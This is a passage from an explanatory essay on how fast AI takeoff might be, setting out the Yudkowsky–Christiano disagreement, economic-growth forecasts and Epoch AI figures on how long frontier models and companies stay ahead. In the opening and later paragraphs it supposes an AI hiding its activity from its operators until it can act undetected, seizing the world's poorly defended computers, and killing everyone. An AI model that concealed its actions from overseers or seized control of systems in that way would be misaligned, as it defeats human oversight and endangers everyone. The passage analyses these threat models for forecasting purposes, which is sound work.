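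Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse AI but denies that its effect must be nearly as large. A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may not have 95% of the ability. Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it was producing far less power. Chimpanzees have most of what goes into a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He also expects AI to behave differently near certain thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

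In his original essay, Christiano replies to the example of chimpanzees that evolution was not optimising them for usefulness. Their uselessness is therefore little evidence of how usefulness improves when someone works at it. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, which should make progress much smoother. Yudkowsky answers that evolution adds a modest number of genes at a time, so a small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to open up many new abilities at once. If evolution could stumble on such a change, AI developers might too.

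Human evolution shows that a small change in design can have huge effects, so nobody can rule out a sudden jump on principle. But developers might first find many weaker systems that still earn money. Yudkowsky says that Christiano's default assumption of smooth progress comes from ignorance about how intelligence works. Yudkowsky's own alternative has a similar weakness, because we can't estimate from a single evolutionary leap how likely developers are to make a similar one.

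They also disagree about the economy in the years before a takeoff. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until an AI breaks from it altogether. His central forecast is growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, without ever passing through 3,000%. He thinks regulations and reluctance will keep most earlier AI systems from having much effect. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because approval and manufacture take most of the time.

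This makes his forecast hard to test early, because decades of smooth growth would fit it. Christiano's is easier to confirm. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about five times the recent rate, and four years of such growth before any one-year doubling would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. Steady gains on AI benchmarks are weaker evidence, because they show only that ability has risen smoothly so far. The dispute is about whether a smooth rise in ability leads to a smooth rise in what AI can do to the world.

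### How far ahead the leaders are

Recent AI development gives some direct evidence about spread. Epoch AI tracked which language model scored highest on its Capabilities Index from March 2023 to June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Another 17 models have since led for a median of about seven weeks, and none has led for as long as 100 days.

These figures are for individual models, so they understate how long companies led. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Some new leaders also beat the previous one by less than the index's margin of error. If Epoch AI had counted only clear changes of leader, several leads would have been moderately longer.

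Followers have stayed fairly close. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer significantly worse. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months. The gap in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 or 15 points a year. An earlier comparison, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at three months.

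National leads have been longer. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Leads this short fit Hanson's account, in which ideas leak and rivals copy, but they probably understate the true gaps. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a case of restricted access, in which Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs ahead of a public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500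 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

The same ability is relevant to a factor Yudkowsky raised in 2008. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized the world's poorly defended computers could defend them against other AIs. Here the developer shared the tool with outsiders, who used it to fix weaknesses, making such a seizure harder. A developer that kept a similar system to itself would have had the opposite effect on spread, and the index would not have recorded its lead.

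A lead also matters more when growth is faster. In four months, an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 1.6%, while one that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows about 190-fold. A project growing at the faster rate could be far larger than any rival four months behind it, even though each rival would reach the same size four months later. To outgrow the rest of the world combined, the project would also need to start large enough and find the chips, energy and customers for that growth without losing much of the gain to trading partners.

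Whether followers would stay four months behind depends on what causes the delay. If they need time to work out what the leader did, their own AI researchers could speed that up, and the lag might shrink along with the doubling time. If they are waiting for chip factories, power stations or government permission, the lag might not shrink at all. It is hard to tell from today's leads which cause matters more, because human researchers and physical construction still largely determine how fast both leaders and followers progress.
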